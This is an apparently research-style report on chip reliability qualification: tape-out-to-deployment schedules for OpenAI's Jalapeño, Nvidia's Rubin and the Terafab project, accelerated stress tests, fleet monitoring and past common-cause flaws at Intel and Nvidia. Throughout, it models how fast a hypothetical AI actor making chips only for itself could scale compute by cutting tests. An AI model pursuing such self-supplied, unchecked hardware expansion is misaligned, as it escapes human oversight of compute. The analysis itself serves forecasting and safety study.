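OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is an example of the schedule for a new design on an existing process. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom to run AI models, and TSMC makes its main processor on N3P, a process it had already qualified. OpenAI (2026) gives nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months because they start when the first team members were hired in mid-2024.

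OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025. By late August 2026 the engineers had been working on real chips for three months, so the first samples must have arrived around May, six months after tape-out. In June the engineers were running AI models on the samples at the intended speed and power. OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* says that Microsoft and other partners would be using the chips by then, with real volume following in 2027. On that schedule, the chip will enter use 13 months after tape-out, which is longer than the design took.

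We can use these dates to estimate a rough schedule for such a chip. Suppose samples arrive six months after tape-out and engineers spend a month checking that the design works. Volume chips need no new masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), so suppose they take five months to make. Three test lots arrive a month apart, and each takes two months to test. The table counts months from tape-out.

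| | Wait for the results | Make chips at risk | Skip the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples arrive | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Volume wafers start | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Tests finish | 10 | 10 | – |
| First volume chips | 15 | 12 | 12 |

Skipping the tests saves three months if the actor would otherwise wait for the results before starting production. It saves no time if the actor would otherwise start production before the results arrive, because the last results come two months before the finished chips.

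An owner in more of a hurry could order volume wafers at tape-out, so that they arrived with the samples in month 6. If getting the software to run on the new chip took three months, as it had for Jalapeño by August, the chips would be ready for use in month 9, and the last test would finish in month 10. Skipping the tests, or testing only the first lot, which would be done by month 8, would therefore save one month. Ordering that early would also risk all those wafers on a design that nobody had yet run, which is probably a bigger gamble than trusting a qualified process to be reliable.

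Nvidia seems to have overlapped testing and production too. Shan and colleagues say that Nvidia taped out the full package for its Rubin processor in October 2025 and was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers in late August 2026, ten months later. If volume modules took five months to make, production of the modules in those systems started by about March. If Rubin's samples took as long as Jalapeño's, they arrived in April. In that case, a 1,000-hour test on complete modules could not have finished before volume production started, but Nvidia may have tested the bare processors earlier. Nvidia took less time from tape-out to first shipment than OpenAI planned for, even though it sells to many customers with strict requirements.

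OpenAI's announcement gives no date for qualification, but the schedule leaves plenty of time for it. The seven months from May to December exceed the upper end of Weebit's range. By August the factory was making a revised version, B0. If B0 counted as the same family as the first version, A0, JEDEC would accept one lot instead of three. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output late in the year. Two months of testing can explain only a small part of the two-year wait between tape-out and full volume.

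OpenAI is not a self-supplying actor, since TSMC makes its chips and other companies will house many of them. Even if it were, dropping the product tests would probably bring forward only the first few thousand chips. Those chips would also be useful only if the data centre had electricity for them, and Shan and colleagues say that data-centre power, not money or floor space, currently limits OpenAI.

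### When a test fails

A failed test can delay production for much longer than the test itself takes. If engineers need a month to find the cause, five months to make corrected wafers and two months to test them, the failure adds eight months. Some problems take several rounds to fix. Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E took 19 months to pass Nvidia's tests.

An actor that makes chips only for itself can start production with a reliability problem that would often hold up a seller. For example, if electromigration tests show that the wiring will last three years, an actor that plans to replace its chips after two can start production immediately and fix the problem in later wafers. A seller that has promised ten years must first fix the process or persuade its customers to accept a shorter lifetime.

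Suppose, using made-up odds, that a new process has a 40% chance of failing a ten-year standard at each attempt. The maker then needs an average of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, extra rounds, which add 5.3 months at eight months each. If the chance of failing a two-year standard is 10%, the average falls to 0.11 extra rounds, or 0.9 months. The lower standard saves more than four months, even though the maker still runs every test.

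The owner can't get this saving by skipping the tests, because it would not know whether its wiring would last three years or three months. It is usually better off running them and accepting worse results. A lower standard helps most with a new process, where failures are more likely and take longest to fix.

### A new process in a new factory

Terafab, a joint venture between Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla, is the existing project closest to a chipmaker that supplies itself. *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* (Carlson and Grush, 2026) reports that it is meant to supply Musk's own companies because existing suppliers can't make enough chips. The complex would make and package both logic and memory chips, and Fortune (2026) puts the cost of the first phase at more than $16.8 billion.

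Musk's team will build and run the Terafab factory on Intel's 14A process under licence, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). The article adds that Terafab has reportedly begun ordering equipment. Musk said on a Tesla earnings call in October 2026 that equipment start-up would begin in the first half of 2027, according to Eastmoney's *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (2026). A test chip would follow, to show that the factory could make chips at all.

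On a SpaceX call that week, Musk said the venture hopes to have a working memory test chip at its Austin research facility in May or June 2027. It is aiming for volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, though Musk put "big error bars" on that date (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). Musk has often missed such dates, and Cherney notes that advanced logic factories in the United States can take three years or more to build. TSMC, which has far more experience, is planning a plant in the next county that would start producing comparable chips only in 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*).

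Terafab's plan leaves 13 to 19 months between the test chip and volume production. All the standard tests would fit into that period, and so would an eight-month insulator test, provided the process stopped changing early enough. But in that time Terafab will also have to raise its yield and move from a research line to a much larger factory, which would need its own qualification under JEDEC's rules. Weebit similarly planned to qualify its memory twice, first with the French research institute Leti and then at SkyWater, an American foundry.

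The licence should help with part of this. If Intel shares its data, Terafab would start with measured activation energies and voltage exponents, so it could estimate its chips' lifetimes from shorter tests. But it would still have to measure whether its own factory fills the wires without gaps and lays down insulators of even thickness.

Testing can hold up chips longer on a new process than it does for a new design on a qualified process. Suppose Terafab settles its recipe and on the same day starts volume wafers and the first of three test lots, with the other two lots following at one-month intervals. As before, wafers take five months and tests take two, so the first volume chips come out in month 5 and the last test results arrive in month 9. Engineers would already have the chip design working on earlier wafers, so little else would delay using the chips. A cautious seller would hold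 them for four months, until the last results arrived. An owner using the chips itself could install them at once and save all four months, or wait for the first lot's results in month 7 and save two.

If the owner also avoided an average of four months of repairs, as in the example with made-up odds, it could start running its chips up to about eight months before a seller that also made chips at risk. A realistic lead is therefore two to eight months for a new factory and zero to three months for a new design on an old process. Installing thousands of chips before any long test has finished is risky, because a flaw in the new process could be in all of them.

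Musk has talked about fast testing, though not in connection with reliability. Sherwood News quotes his plan to make masks, make chips and test them in one building, which would give an "incredibly fast recursive loop" for improving designs. Having the mask shop on site would shorten each design fix, though the wafers would still spend months in the factory. EVWire quotes Musk as saying that each of Terafab's two factories will make only one chip design, and that very high output will allow quick testing. With one design per factory, product qualification would be a single campaign instead of dozens, and high output would make it faster to find which production steps were slow or unnecessary.

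Terafab may also have less freedom to lower its standards than its ownership suggests. According to Carlson and Grush, one of its two chips will go mainly into cars, robotaxis and humanoid robots, and the other is a high-power chip for space. Tesla sells its cars to outside customers, who expect them to last many years, and a failed processor in orbit is hard to replace. The short lives and high failure rates in the earlier examples suit chips in a data centre, where a technician or robot can swap a bad module.

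### Whether the wait is physical

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung chip factory in the United States argues that even very capable AI would speed up chipmaking only a little. In the engineer's scenario, an AI does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and the advanced chip industry's capacity grows by roughly 17 to 18% a year over the next two or three years instead of 14%. The engineer thinks physical delays limit growth more than engineering effort does. Concrete takes about a month to cure, lithography machines take many months to build, and wafers take months to pass through the factory. The engineer counts reliability qualification among these delays because no amount of analysis can reveal a slow failure before it has had time to develop.

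The length of a reliability test depends partly on how long someone wants the chip to last, and Weebit's examples range from three years for a phone to 15 for a car. Any owner that uses its own chips could choose that lifetime, with or without AI. This weakens the comparison with concrete, because a factory floor has to carry its load whoever owns the building, so the builder can't settle for half-cured concrete. AI might help by choosing which tests to repeat after a process change, or by finding the cause of a failure in days instead of weeks.

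The engineer's argument still holds for failures nobody has anticipated. An owner can require a shorter life from a wire because it knows roughly how wires wear out. With a new material, it may not know what to look for, so it has to wait for failures to appear. An actor that makes its own chips can do some of that waiting while the chips are in use.

The other delays on the engineer's list are also much longer than the tests. Building a factory takes 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and raising yield on a leading process has historically taken one to two years. The engineer estimates that AI could shorten construction by three to six months through better planning, about as much as an actor making chips only for itself might save on qualification.

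Those savings happen once for each new factory or process and don't make later capacity grow faster. With capacity growing at 14% a year, getting every chip three months earlier gives about 3% more capacity on any given date. An actor whose capacity doubled every year would have 19% more.

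## Faster tests, and testing while the chips are in use

An actor that makes chips only for itself can learn sooner how long they will last by stressing samples harder, planning the stress tests better, or using its installed chips as the sample. The harshest stress tests take seconds, but they work best for checking a process that slower tests have already measured. The installed chips give the best measure of the failure rate. Running a small group of them hotter and at a higher voltage than the rest can also give early warning of wear-out.

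### Breaking an insulator in six seconds

In a ramped-voltage test, engineers steadily raise the voltage on a test capacitor until its insulator breaks down, instead of holding the voltage constant and waiting. The test takes about 5 to 15 seconds, according to Martin and Vollertsen's *An introduction to fast wafer level reliability monitoring* (2004). The test structures can sit in the scribe line, the strip between chips that the saw later destroys, so they don't need separate wafers.

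To compare a ramp with a slow test, engineers add up the damage at each voltage along the way. If an insulator's life is proportional to *V*^(−*n*), a ramp that rises by *R* volts per second and ends in breakdown at *V*b does as much damage as holding the film at a fixed voltage *V*₀ for a time

*t* = [*V*b / (*R*(*n* + 1))] × (*V*b / *V*₀)^*n*

The gate capacitors in the earlier example lasted an hour at 1.5 V and three weeks at 1.3 V, which makes *n* about 43. If engineers started at 0.75 V and added 0.2 V per second, these capacitors would break down after six seconds, at about 1.88 V. If they raised the voltage a tenth as fast, the capacitors would break down at about 1.78 V. Engineers can calculate *n* from these two breakdown voltages instead of running the three-week test.

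Several manufacturers have checked this method on the insulator between wires. At GlobalFoundries, Aubel, Feustel and colleagues calculated the effect of voltage from ramps at different speeds and confirmed it with slow tests (*Comprehensive characterization of BEOL-TDDB performance*, 2009). At UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, Lin and Su needed only two ramp speeds and found a very good match with slow tests (*Correlation Between TDDB and VRDB for Low-k Dielectrics*, 2010). But at IBM, Chen, McLaughlin and colleagues found only some correlation in a 45-nanometre process and concluded that ramps couldn't replace slow tests for qualification (*A Comparison of Voltage Ramp and Time Dependent Dielectric Breakdown Tests*, 2007).

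Small errors may account for some of the disagreement. The two ramps in the example differ by only 95 millivolts at breakdown, and a 5-millivolt error in that gap changes the predicted life at 0.75 V about eightfold. Testing thousands of capacitors would average out random errors, but it wouldn't correct a wrong formula. Two high-voltage tests can give matching results and still predict the wrong life at low voltage. Lin and Su matched their tests using the root-E model, which Jeong and colleagues later found too conservative for newer insulators.

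*A Realistic Method for Time-Dependent Dielectric Breakdown Reliability Analysis* combines the two kinds of test. It uses slow constant-voltage tests to measure the spread of failure times and the effect of voltage, and voltage ramps on the production line to measure how the gaps between wires vary from chip to chip. This split seems right, because the gaps can change with every wafer but the physics of the insulator doesn't.

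### Wires that heat themselves

For a quick electromigration test, engineers pass so much current through a wire that it heats itself, so they don't need an oven. In the SWEAT method (standard wafer-level electromigration accelerated test), a control loop keeps adjusting the current to speed up the damage by a constant factor. Martin and Vollertsen give a stress time of 50 to 100 seconds and temperatures as high as 600 °C for copper. Huang, Chien and Huang say in *Some practical concerns on isothermal electromigration tests* (2001) that a related method, which holds the wire's temperature constant, can cut the test from months to minutes.

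The evidence on SWEAT is mixed. Martin and Vollertsen cite studies of aluminium and copper wires in which it predicted the same lifetimes as slow tests on packaged wires, and the wires failed in the same way. But FormFactor's *3 key advantages wafer level reliability* says that engineers now consider such tests useful mostly for spotting defects and process changes, not for predicting wear-out. FormFactor sells equipment for running the slower tests on whole wafers, so it benefits from this view.

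The extrapolation gives some reason to agree with FormFactor. A 0.1 eV error in the activation energy throws off the forecast for 105 °C by a factor of 5.7 when engineers start from 600 °C, compared with 3.3 from 350 °C. The layout of the test wire also affects the results. According to Martin and Vollertsen, a supply line that is too narrow overheats the via next to the test wire, which can then fail in a way unrelated to the product. A supply line that is too wide cools the test wire and makes it seem to last longer.

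Slottke, Kamaladasa and colleagues at Intel took a more cautious approach in *Wafer-level electromigration for reliability monitoring* (2015). They stressed wires on the wafer and compared them with packaged samples at sixteen positions. The failure times matched without extrapolation, and the wafer test gave results sooner, presumably because the samples didn't need packaging.

None of this saves much calendar time on the wiring, since the ordinary electromigration tests take only a week or two. The insulator tests could be cut from three weeks to an afternoon, if the actor can trust the conversion.

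### Failures that only the test causes

Escobar and Meeker (2006) warn in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* that high stress can cause failures that would never happen in normal use. In one of their examples, a new kind of failure appeared only at the harshest test condition, and including those results led to physically impossible estimates of life in normal use. In another, a manufacturer made a costly effort to remove a failure that only the test could produce.

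They also quote R. A. Evans, who wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 were not unreasonable but that much larger ones mostly meant "lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". Chip engineers use factors far above 10. In the ramp example, the power law implies that six seconds do as much damage to a small capacitor as a billion years at 0.75 V. The ramp may still be a good test of whether the film is as thick as it should be, but the billion-year figure is not reliable.

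An overly harsh test can also hide a real failure, such as the voids that stress migration opens in copper. In *Stress-Induced Voiding Under Vias Connected To Wide Cu Metal Leads*, Ogawa, McPherson and colleagues at Texas Instruments baked copper wiring for 500 hours at temperatures from 100 to 250 °C. Voids formed under vias that sat on wide wires, fastest at about 190 °C and much more slowly above 200 °C. By their formula, a bake at 250 °C produces voids at only a tenth of the peak rate, so an engineer who raised the temperature to save time could pass a faulty process. The choice of sample also mattered, because vias connected to long, narrow wires showed no significant voiding after as much as 3,000 hours.

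By the same formula, the peak rate is only about 16 times the rate at 85 °C, so simulating two years of service at 85 °C takes at least 1,100 hours. The engineers also found that heating the copper after plating, before sealing it in, cut the failure rate at least tenfold.

The safest use of a quick test is to compare new wafers with earlier ones that passed the slow tests, because that requires no extrapolation. Martin and Vollertsen suggest that testing one lot a week may be enough for a mature process, but that checks every three months nearly always come too late to fix a problem before packaged chips start failing. An actor with a licensed process could run the same ramps on its own wafers and on the licensor's. If the results matched, it would have evidence within a day that its insulators were as good as ones that had already passed.

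Quick tests are poor at finding rare defects. Martin and Vollertsen give a typical target of fewer than five gate-insulator defects per square centimetre. A test structure in the scribe line covers at most about a ten-thousandth of a square centimetre, so engineers would need about 2,000 structures to expect one defect at that density. Martin and Vollertsen address this by pooling results over many lots.

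### Choosing the stress step by step

In *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (August 2026), Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov tried to improve test planning instead. Engineers normally fix the temperature and voltage in advance and apply them to every sample. In this study, a program picks new conditions after each measurement.

They simulated a device subject to transistor ageing, electromigration and insulator breakdown. The aim was to make the transistors drift by 0.09 V, enough to measure their ageing, before the wiring or the insulator failed. At each step a planning program chose a voltage, a current, a temperature between about 52 and 102 °C, and a duration of 50 to 200 hours. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of choices and increasingly concentrates on those that have gone well. A statistical filter updated the estimate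 of the device's ageing after each measurement.

The planner succeeded in 20.4% of its first 500 runs and 54.2% of its last 500. Choosing the stress at random succeeded in 16% of runs, and using a fixed stress in 22%. The planner learned to gather information early, reduce the stress as damage built up, and rely more on heat than on voltage near the end.

But all 5,000 runs used the same simulated device, which the program could reset, whereas a laboratory can wear out a real chip only once. The improvement therefore shows that the search can find a good plan for a device it has already broken many times, not that it would do well on a new one. The planner also had exact data on the damage to the wiring and insulator, which engineers testing a real chip can only infer from signs such as rising resistance or leakage.

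The parameters were also assumptions. Elhagrasy and colleagues set them so that all three kinds of damage would take about equally long under typical stress, because that makes planning hardest. In shorter searches of 500 runs, the planner succeeded 15% of the time with the original parameters and 83% of the time when the device's ageing parameters were 10% more favourable. When they were 10% less favourable, it never succeeded, even with four times as many runs. A simulation like this can't show which of these cases a real factory would face, or whether its chips would fail in a way that the model leaves out.

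The planner didn't save time either. Its best plan took 119 steps, or about eight months to 2.7 years at 50 to 200 hours per step. Process qualification avoids most of the conflict between the three kinds of damage by using separate wires, capacitors and transistors. Adaptive planning might be more useful for finished chips, where engineers can't stress one part without stressing the others.

Other recent work speeds up the calculations that accompany the tests. *SMART* (2026) uses machine learning to speed up estimates of how random ageing and manufacturing differences slow a digital circuit. *Accelerating NBTI Aging Evaluation via Physics-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how a transistor's current changes over up to 1,000 seconds of stress. Its predictions almost match those of a detailed physical simulation, but that comparison includes no measured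 transistors. *Quality Control of Lifetime Drift in Discrete Electrical Parameters in Semiconductor Devices* (2025) uses the drift in stress-test data to decide how strict the factory's final test should be. These methods could reduce an actor's computing time and the number of chips it rejects, but it would still have to stress real samples for as long as before.

### The fleet as a life test

Data from chips in service need no acceleration factor, because the chips run the real workload at the real temperature. There are also far more of them than any laboratory would test. The table compares the standard high-temperature operating life (HTOL) test with 100,000 chips that have each run for 1,000 hours.

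| | HTOL sample | Fleet in service |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 231 | 100,000 |
| Hours on the clock | 231,000 | 100 million |
| Hours of service represented, chips at 55 °C | 18 million | 100 million |
| Hours of service represented, chips at 85 °C | 2.25 million | 100 million |
| Age each chip has reached, at 55 °C | 8.9 years | 6 weeks |
| Age each chip has reached, at 85 °C | 13 months | 6 weeks |

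At 85 °C, the fleet passes the HTOL total in less than a day. If the true failure rate were 1% a year, the actor would see about 114 failures in the first 1,000 hours and would know the rate to within about 20%. The actor would also find rare flaws. A defect that affects one chip in 10,000 has only a 2% chance of being in the HTOL sample, but about ten chips in the fleet would have it.

The drawback, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that no chip in the fleet is more than six weeks old. However many chips the fleet has, the actor learns almost nothing about how they will hold up in month twelve.

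Suppose a fleet of 100,000 chips has a wiring flaw that will make half of them fail by month 18 (failure times are lognormal, with σ = 0.3), and that other causes make 1% of chips fail each year. By month 6, the flaw would have caused about 13 failures and the other causes about 500. The actor would probably notice the flaw in month 8, when it caused about 260 failures, three times the usual monthly total. If the actor ordered replacements at the end of that month and they took five months to make, one chip in seven would have failed by the time they were ready.

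A fleet that grows gradually gives a little more warning, because the oldest chips have aged more than the others. But the factory will probably have changed its process since it made those chips.

### A group that ages ahead of the rest

The actor can get the warning back by making some chips age faster. Constant use speeds up transistor ageing, as do heat and voltage, according to *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The actor could keep 100 modules from the fleet busy and run them at 105 °C instead of 85 °C and at 0.78 V instead of 0.75 V. The next table gives estimates of how quickly these modules would reach two years of wear, using the activation energies and exponents from earlier examples and Ogawa's formula for voids. The insulator rows include only the effect of voltage.

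| Kind of wear | Speed compared with the fleet | Time to reach two years of wear |
|---|---|---|
| Gate insulator | 5.6× | 4 months |
| Electromigration | 4.7× | 5 months |
| Inner spacer | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Voids that form without current | 2.5× | 10 months |
| Solder joints | 1× | 24 months |

In the flawed-wiring example, about 20 of the 100 modules would fail within the first three months, when the actor would normally expect none or one. Replacements ordered then would arrive in month 8, about when the first extra failures became visible in the rest of the fleet. The actor could also lower the fleet's temperature or voltage immediately, which would slow the wear in every chip.

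If none of the 100 modules failed before reaching two years of wear, the actor could be 90% confident that fewer than 2.3% of the fleet would wear out by that point. The 100 modules are only 0.1% of the fleet, and they still do useful work while they age.

More stress would give an earlier but less reliable result. Adding 0.1 V, as in the example based on Microchip's processors, would wear out the gate insulator of a 0.75 V chip about 250 times as fast. The modules might then fail from insulator breakdown that the fleet would never reach, before their wiring had aged enough to show anything. All the factors in the table are below Evans's 10, but engineers should still cut open each failed module and decide whether the same damage could occur at normal settings. Otherwise, the actor might slow down 100,000 chips because of a failure that only the extra stress caused.

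Running modules at a steady, higher temperature doesn't add the temperature swings that wear out solder joints. To test the joints faster, the actor could make the group start and stop its work more often than the fleet does. Six times as many swings would wear the joints about six times as fast. The actor should also add modules from each month's production to the group, because modules made in the first month won't have a flaw that first appeared in production in the sixth.

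### Sensors inside the chips

With ageing sensors on every chip, the actor doesn't have to wait for failures to see how its chips are ageing. proteanTecs sells timing-margin circuits that can keep taking readings in service without interrupting the workload, according to Rajendiran's report of the company's webinar. The company also offers software that picks the chips that best represent the variation in a batch, for example 50 out of 1,000. An actor could use similar software to choose which chips to age ahead of the rest.

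Sensors work especially well for transistor ageing, because most of it happens early. If the threshold shift grows as the fourth root of time, chips reach about half of their two-year shift after 1,000 hours. The actor could forecast the rest from the fleet's sensor readings with little extrapolation, and set clock speeds accordingly.

It could also let the chips adjust their own voltage as they age. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) describes raising a processor's voltage to compensate as its transistors slow. Babu and colleagues cite a review that found timing-error monitoring and voltage adjustment to be the most common ways of dealing with ageing. But a chip that keeps correcting its voltage will show a steady timing margin while its transistors slow and its insulators wear faster, so the actor would have to track the voltage as well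 as the margin.

Other kinds of wear need sensors for resistance and leakage. Elhagrasy and colleagues point to a sensor that Rendón and colleagues built in a 12-nanometre process, which adds up the leakage through a transistor's gate to measure the risk of breakdown. Such a sensor monitors only a small area of insulator, but the first breakdown on a large chip can happen anywhere. The modules running hot and at raised voltage would probably give earlier warning of sudden failures, because their whole area is under test.

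## Flaws that make the whole fleet fail together

The main reason to age some modules ahead of the rest is to get early warning of common-cause failure, in which one flaw makes a large share of chips fail at about the same time. Chips can pass the standard tests and still have such a flaw. Intel has sold chips with one twice, and Nvidia once. An AI actor that makes chips only for itself could work around a shared flaw more cheaply than a seller, but it would have fewer other chips to fall back on.

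### Why spares and restarts stop working

If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips fail each year, independently, one fails about every nine hours. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release*, says that hardware in large AI clusters fails every few hours. After each failure, a spare takes over and the training job restarts from its last saved state. Replacements take five months to make, and the owner should expect about 417 failures in that time. Chance would rarely push the total above 480, so 480 spares, or about 0.5% of the fleet, are enough.

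Meta keeps a much larger reserve in Prometheus, the gigawatt-scale cluster described in *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). More than 11% of the cluster's AI chips have failed or are idle spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). The figure combines failed chips and spares, so it doesn't show how often the chips fail or whether they share a flaw.

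Even a reserve that size would not be enough in the earlier example, where a wiring flaw makes half the chips fail by month 18. An 11% reserve would run out in month 13. The spares would have the same flaw, though any that had sat idle would probably last about a year once in use.

Restarting jobs after each failure would stop working sooner. By the middle of month 10, fewer than 2% of the chips would have failed from the flaw, but another chip would be failing every half hour. If a restart takes half an hour, a job using the whole fleet would hardly advance. If the owner split the fleet among ten separate jobs, each would stop only about every five hours, so the owner could continue with smaller jobs for a while.

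Average failure rates hide this danger. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a formula for permanent losses in a cluster:

λ_eff = λ_ind + Σ φ_d λ_d

Here λ_ind is the rate of independent failures, λ_d is the yearly rate of each kind of shared event, and φ_d is the share of capacity it destroys. Suppose the independent rate is 1% a year and there is a 2% yearly chance of losing half the fleet. The average loss is then 2% a year, but the owner would lose about 1% in most years and about half the fleet in one year out of 50. No sensible number of spares would cover the loss of half the fleet.

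### One process, one design, one factory

A flaw in a manufacturing process can affect every design made on it. A mistake in a design affects every copy, whichever factory makes it. A badly adjusted machine affects whatever one production line makes until someone notices. An actor with one process, one design and one factory is fully exposed to all three. A cloud company that runs Nvidia's, AMD's and its own chips is less exposed. However, TSMC makes most of those chips, so a flaw in a TSMC process could affect several brands.

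Engineers who design safety systems for nuclear plants measure this risk with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also occur in its identical partners. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) estimates it by scoring protections such as diversity, physical separation and testing, rather than by counting failures. In one case study, it estimates 0.045 for a group of processors and 0.429 for their software. A mistake in a chip's layout resembles the software case because the factory copies it onto every chip.

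Published failure rates from data centres don't show how common such flaws are. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), which covers one company's data centres, explicitly leaves out "bad batches" of devices.

### Intel's Cougar Point chipset

In January 2011, Intel stopped shipping Cougar Point, a support chip that connected its new processors to disk drives and other devices, because some of the disk ports could degrade over time. *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Shimpi, 2011) traces the fault to a transistor in a clock circuit. Intel had put too much voltage on the transistor's thin insulator, and the resulting leakage could grow until the ports failed. The transistor was left over from an older design, and the chip no longer needed it.

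The chip was made on an old 65-nanometre process and had passed the usual tests. *Intel Chipset Design Flaw for 'Sandy Bridge' Chips Will Cost Time, Money* (Burt, 2011) reports that Intel and the PC makers had tested it under conditions involving temperature, voltage and time. Complaints began after Intel had built about 100,000 chips. By the end of January, it had shipped nearly 8 million, according to The Register's *Intel shakes off $1bn chipset flaw* (2011). Intel expected about 5% to fail within three years of normal use, and up to three times as many in hot or heavily used computers.

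The standard sample of 231 chips was large enough to reveal the fault, although Shimpi (2011), in *Intel Discovers Bug in 6-Series Chipset*, at first attributed the miss to the fault's rarity, which made it hard to see in small quantities. If the operating life test had aged the faulty transistor by three years, about 12 of the chips would have failed, and the chance of no failures would have been less than one in 100,000. So either the test aged the transistor by much less, or engineers passed chips whose ports had already weakened. The second is possible because a disk port repeats a failed transfer, which hides the first errors.

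A longer test might have caught the flaw. For a chip running at 85 °C, 1,000 test hours represent 13 months of use. If the transistor wears out with *m* = 3, a product with this flaw would pass the standard test 54% of the time and a 2,000-hour test less than 1% of the time. A harsher test would have been quicker. Once Intel knew where to look, it used raised temperature and voltage to confirm the fault and estimate the failure rate in about a week.

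Shimpi reports that Intel introduced the flaw in the B version of the chip, the only one it sold to customers. An actor that relied on test results from an earlier version of its chip would miss a flaw like this one.

The final bill was $733 million (Intel, 2012). Of the first charge of $311 million, only $67 million was for the chips. The rest went towards repairing and replacing customers' systems, which an actor making chips only for itself would not owe anyone. Such an actor could also have moved its disks to the two ports that worked. Within a week of the announcement, Intel resumed shipping the flawed chip to computer makers that agreed to use it only in systems the fault didn't affect (Intel, 2011). It began shipping the repaired version in February. The repair was fast because it changed only the upper metal layers, so Intel could apply it to chips already in production.

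If *m* was 3, an owner that replaced its chips after two years would have lost only about 1.5% of them. An actor making chips only for itself could therefore have tolerated the Cougar Point flaw, even though it was very damaging for a company selling the chips.

### Nvidia's notebook chips

In July 2008, Nvidia announced that some of its notebook graphics chips and chipsets were failing in use at higher than normal rates. It blamed a weak combination of chip and packaging materials. In its next quarterly filing, reprinted by DV Hardware, Nvidia estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $196 million and acknowledged that it had not found the root cause. It had sold the chips "in significant quantities", though it told HEXUS that only a very small percentage of notebook chips were affected (HEXUS's *Just notebooks, honest*). Unconfirmed reports from Taiwan, cited by CDRinfo, pointed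 to the GeForce 8500M series, which had gone on sale about a year earlier.

The chips had presumably passed the usual package tests, since notebook makers bought them in volume. Nvidia saw no abnormal failure rates outside certain notebooks, which suggests that how people used them mattered. By JEDEC's conversion for solder, a chip that warms by 60 °C ten times a day takes 21 months to accumulate as much wear as the standard test's 2,300 temperature cycles cause. An AI chip that warms by 40 °C every hour takes 20 months, so an AI data centre could wear out a weak package about as fast as such a notebook.

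A longer cycling test might have exposed the weak materials, but switching the chips on and off inside real notebooks would have been more likely to.

Nvidia switched production to materials it considered more robust and worked with notebook makers on software to manage the heat. An actor that ran its own data centre could manage the heat immediately by keeping the load on its chips steady. New materials would help only new chips, and if the actor had one packaging line, every module it had already installed would have the weak materials.

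### Intel's desktop processors

Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors wore out early because of firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* locates the damage in a clock circuit that ages quickly at high voltage and temperature. Intel found that the cores need a higher minimum voltage as the damage accumulates, and the computers then crash.

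Hannaford, who works for Intel, gives four causes. Some motherboards exceeded Intel's power guidance, and a boost feature kept processors running fast when they were hot. The firmware also requested voltages that were too high, both in general and while the processor was idle or lightly loaded.

The standard life test would probably not have shown this, because engineers set the voltage in the test, while the firmware requested it in customers' computers. Suppose the firmware asked for 10% more than the test voltage and the circuit aged in the same way as the p-type transistors in Wang's review. At the same temperature, the circuit would age about eight times as fast as in the test, so 1,000 test hours would equal only about 120 hours of use. Doubling the length of the test would not help much. Engineers could have found the excess voltage within days by running processors in ordinary computers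 with the release firmware and recording the voltage.

The first of these processors went on sale in October 2022, and Intel announced the root cause in September 2024. By then, users had been dealing with instability for 18 months or more, according to Wyciślik-Wilson in *Intel finally determines cause of processor instability issues*. Intel took more than half a year to find the cause (heise online's *Defective Raptor Lake CPUs*). In December 2025, Intel still said the problem affected "some" processors, without saying what share, and its root-cause statement gives no cost.

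Intel released firmware that blocks voltage requests above 1.55 V to prevent damage in processors that were still stable, but it could not reverse damage that had already occurred.

A self-supplying actor would probably notice such a flaw sooner, because all its servers are alike and it can read the voltage of every chip. But it would also be more vulnerable to a bad firmware setting, since one update could reach the whole fleet at once.

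### Which tests to keep

A few samples are enough to find a flaw that affects every chip. If a flaw would kill half the chips within a year, the chance that ten samples aged by a year would all survive is about one in a thousand. For a flaw that would kill 5% of them, 45 samples give a 90% chance of at least one failure. At $30,000 each, 45 modules cost $1.35 million, compared with $6.9 million for the standard 231. The samples must be aged by the equivalent of a full year, though, and they should come from several production lots and from the version that the actor intends to install.

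These tests are the most likely to reveal a shared flaw in the first year of use. The times are for chips that run at 85 °C.

| Test | Shared flaw it could reveal | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage log from real servers with final firmware | Settings that wear chips out too fast | Days |
| Electromigration | Badly filled wires, limits set too high | 1–2 weeks |
| Insulator breakdown | Thin or weak insulators | 3 weeks |
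| Bake without current | Voids near vias | 3–4 weeks |
| Power cycling in the actor's own servers | Weak package materials or solder joints | 4 weeks, for hourly swings of 40 °C |
| Operating life test of the final version | Overstressed transistors and unexpected faults | 5 weeks |

A careful actor would keep all six tests. They take about five weeks when run in parallel, so they need not delay at-risk production. The large early-life sample and the year-long insulator tests are better candidates for cutting.

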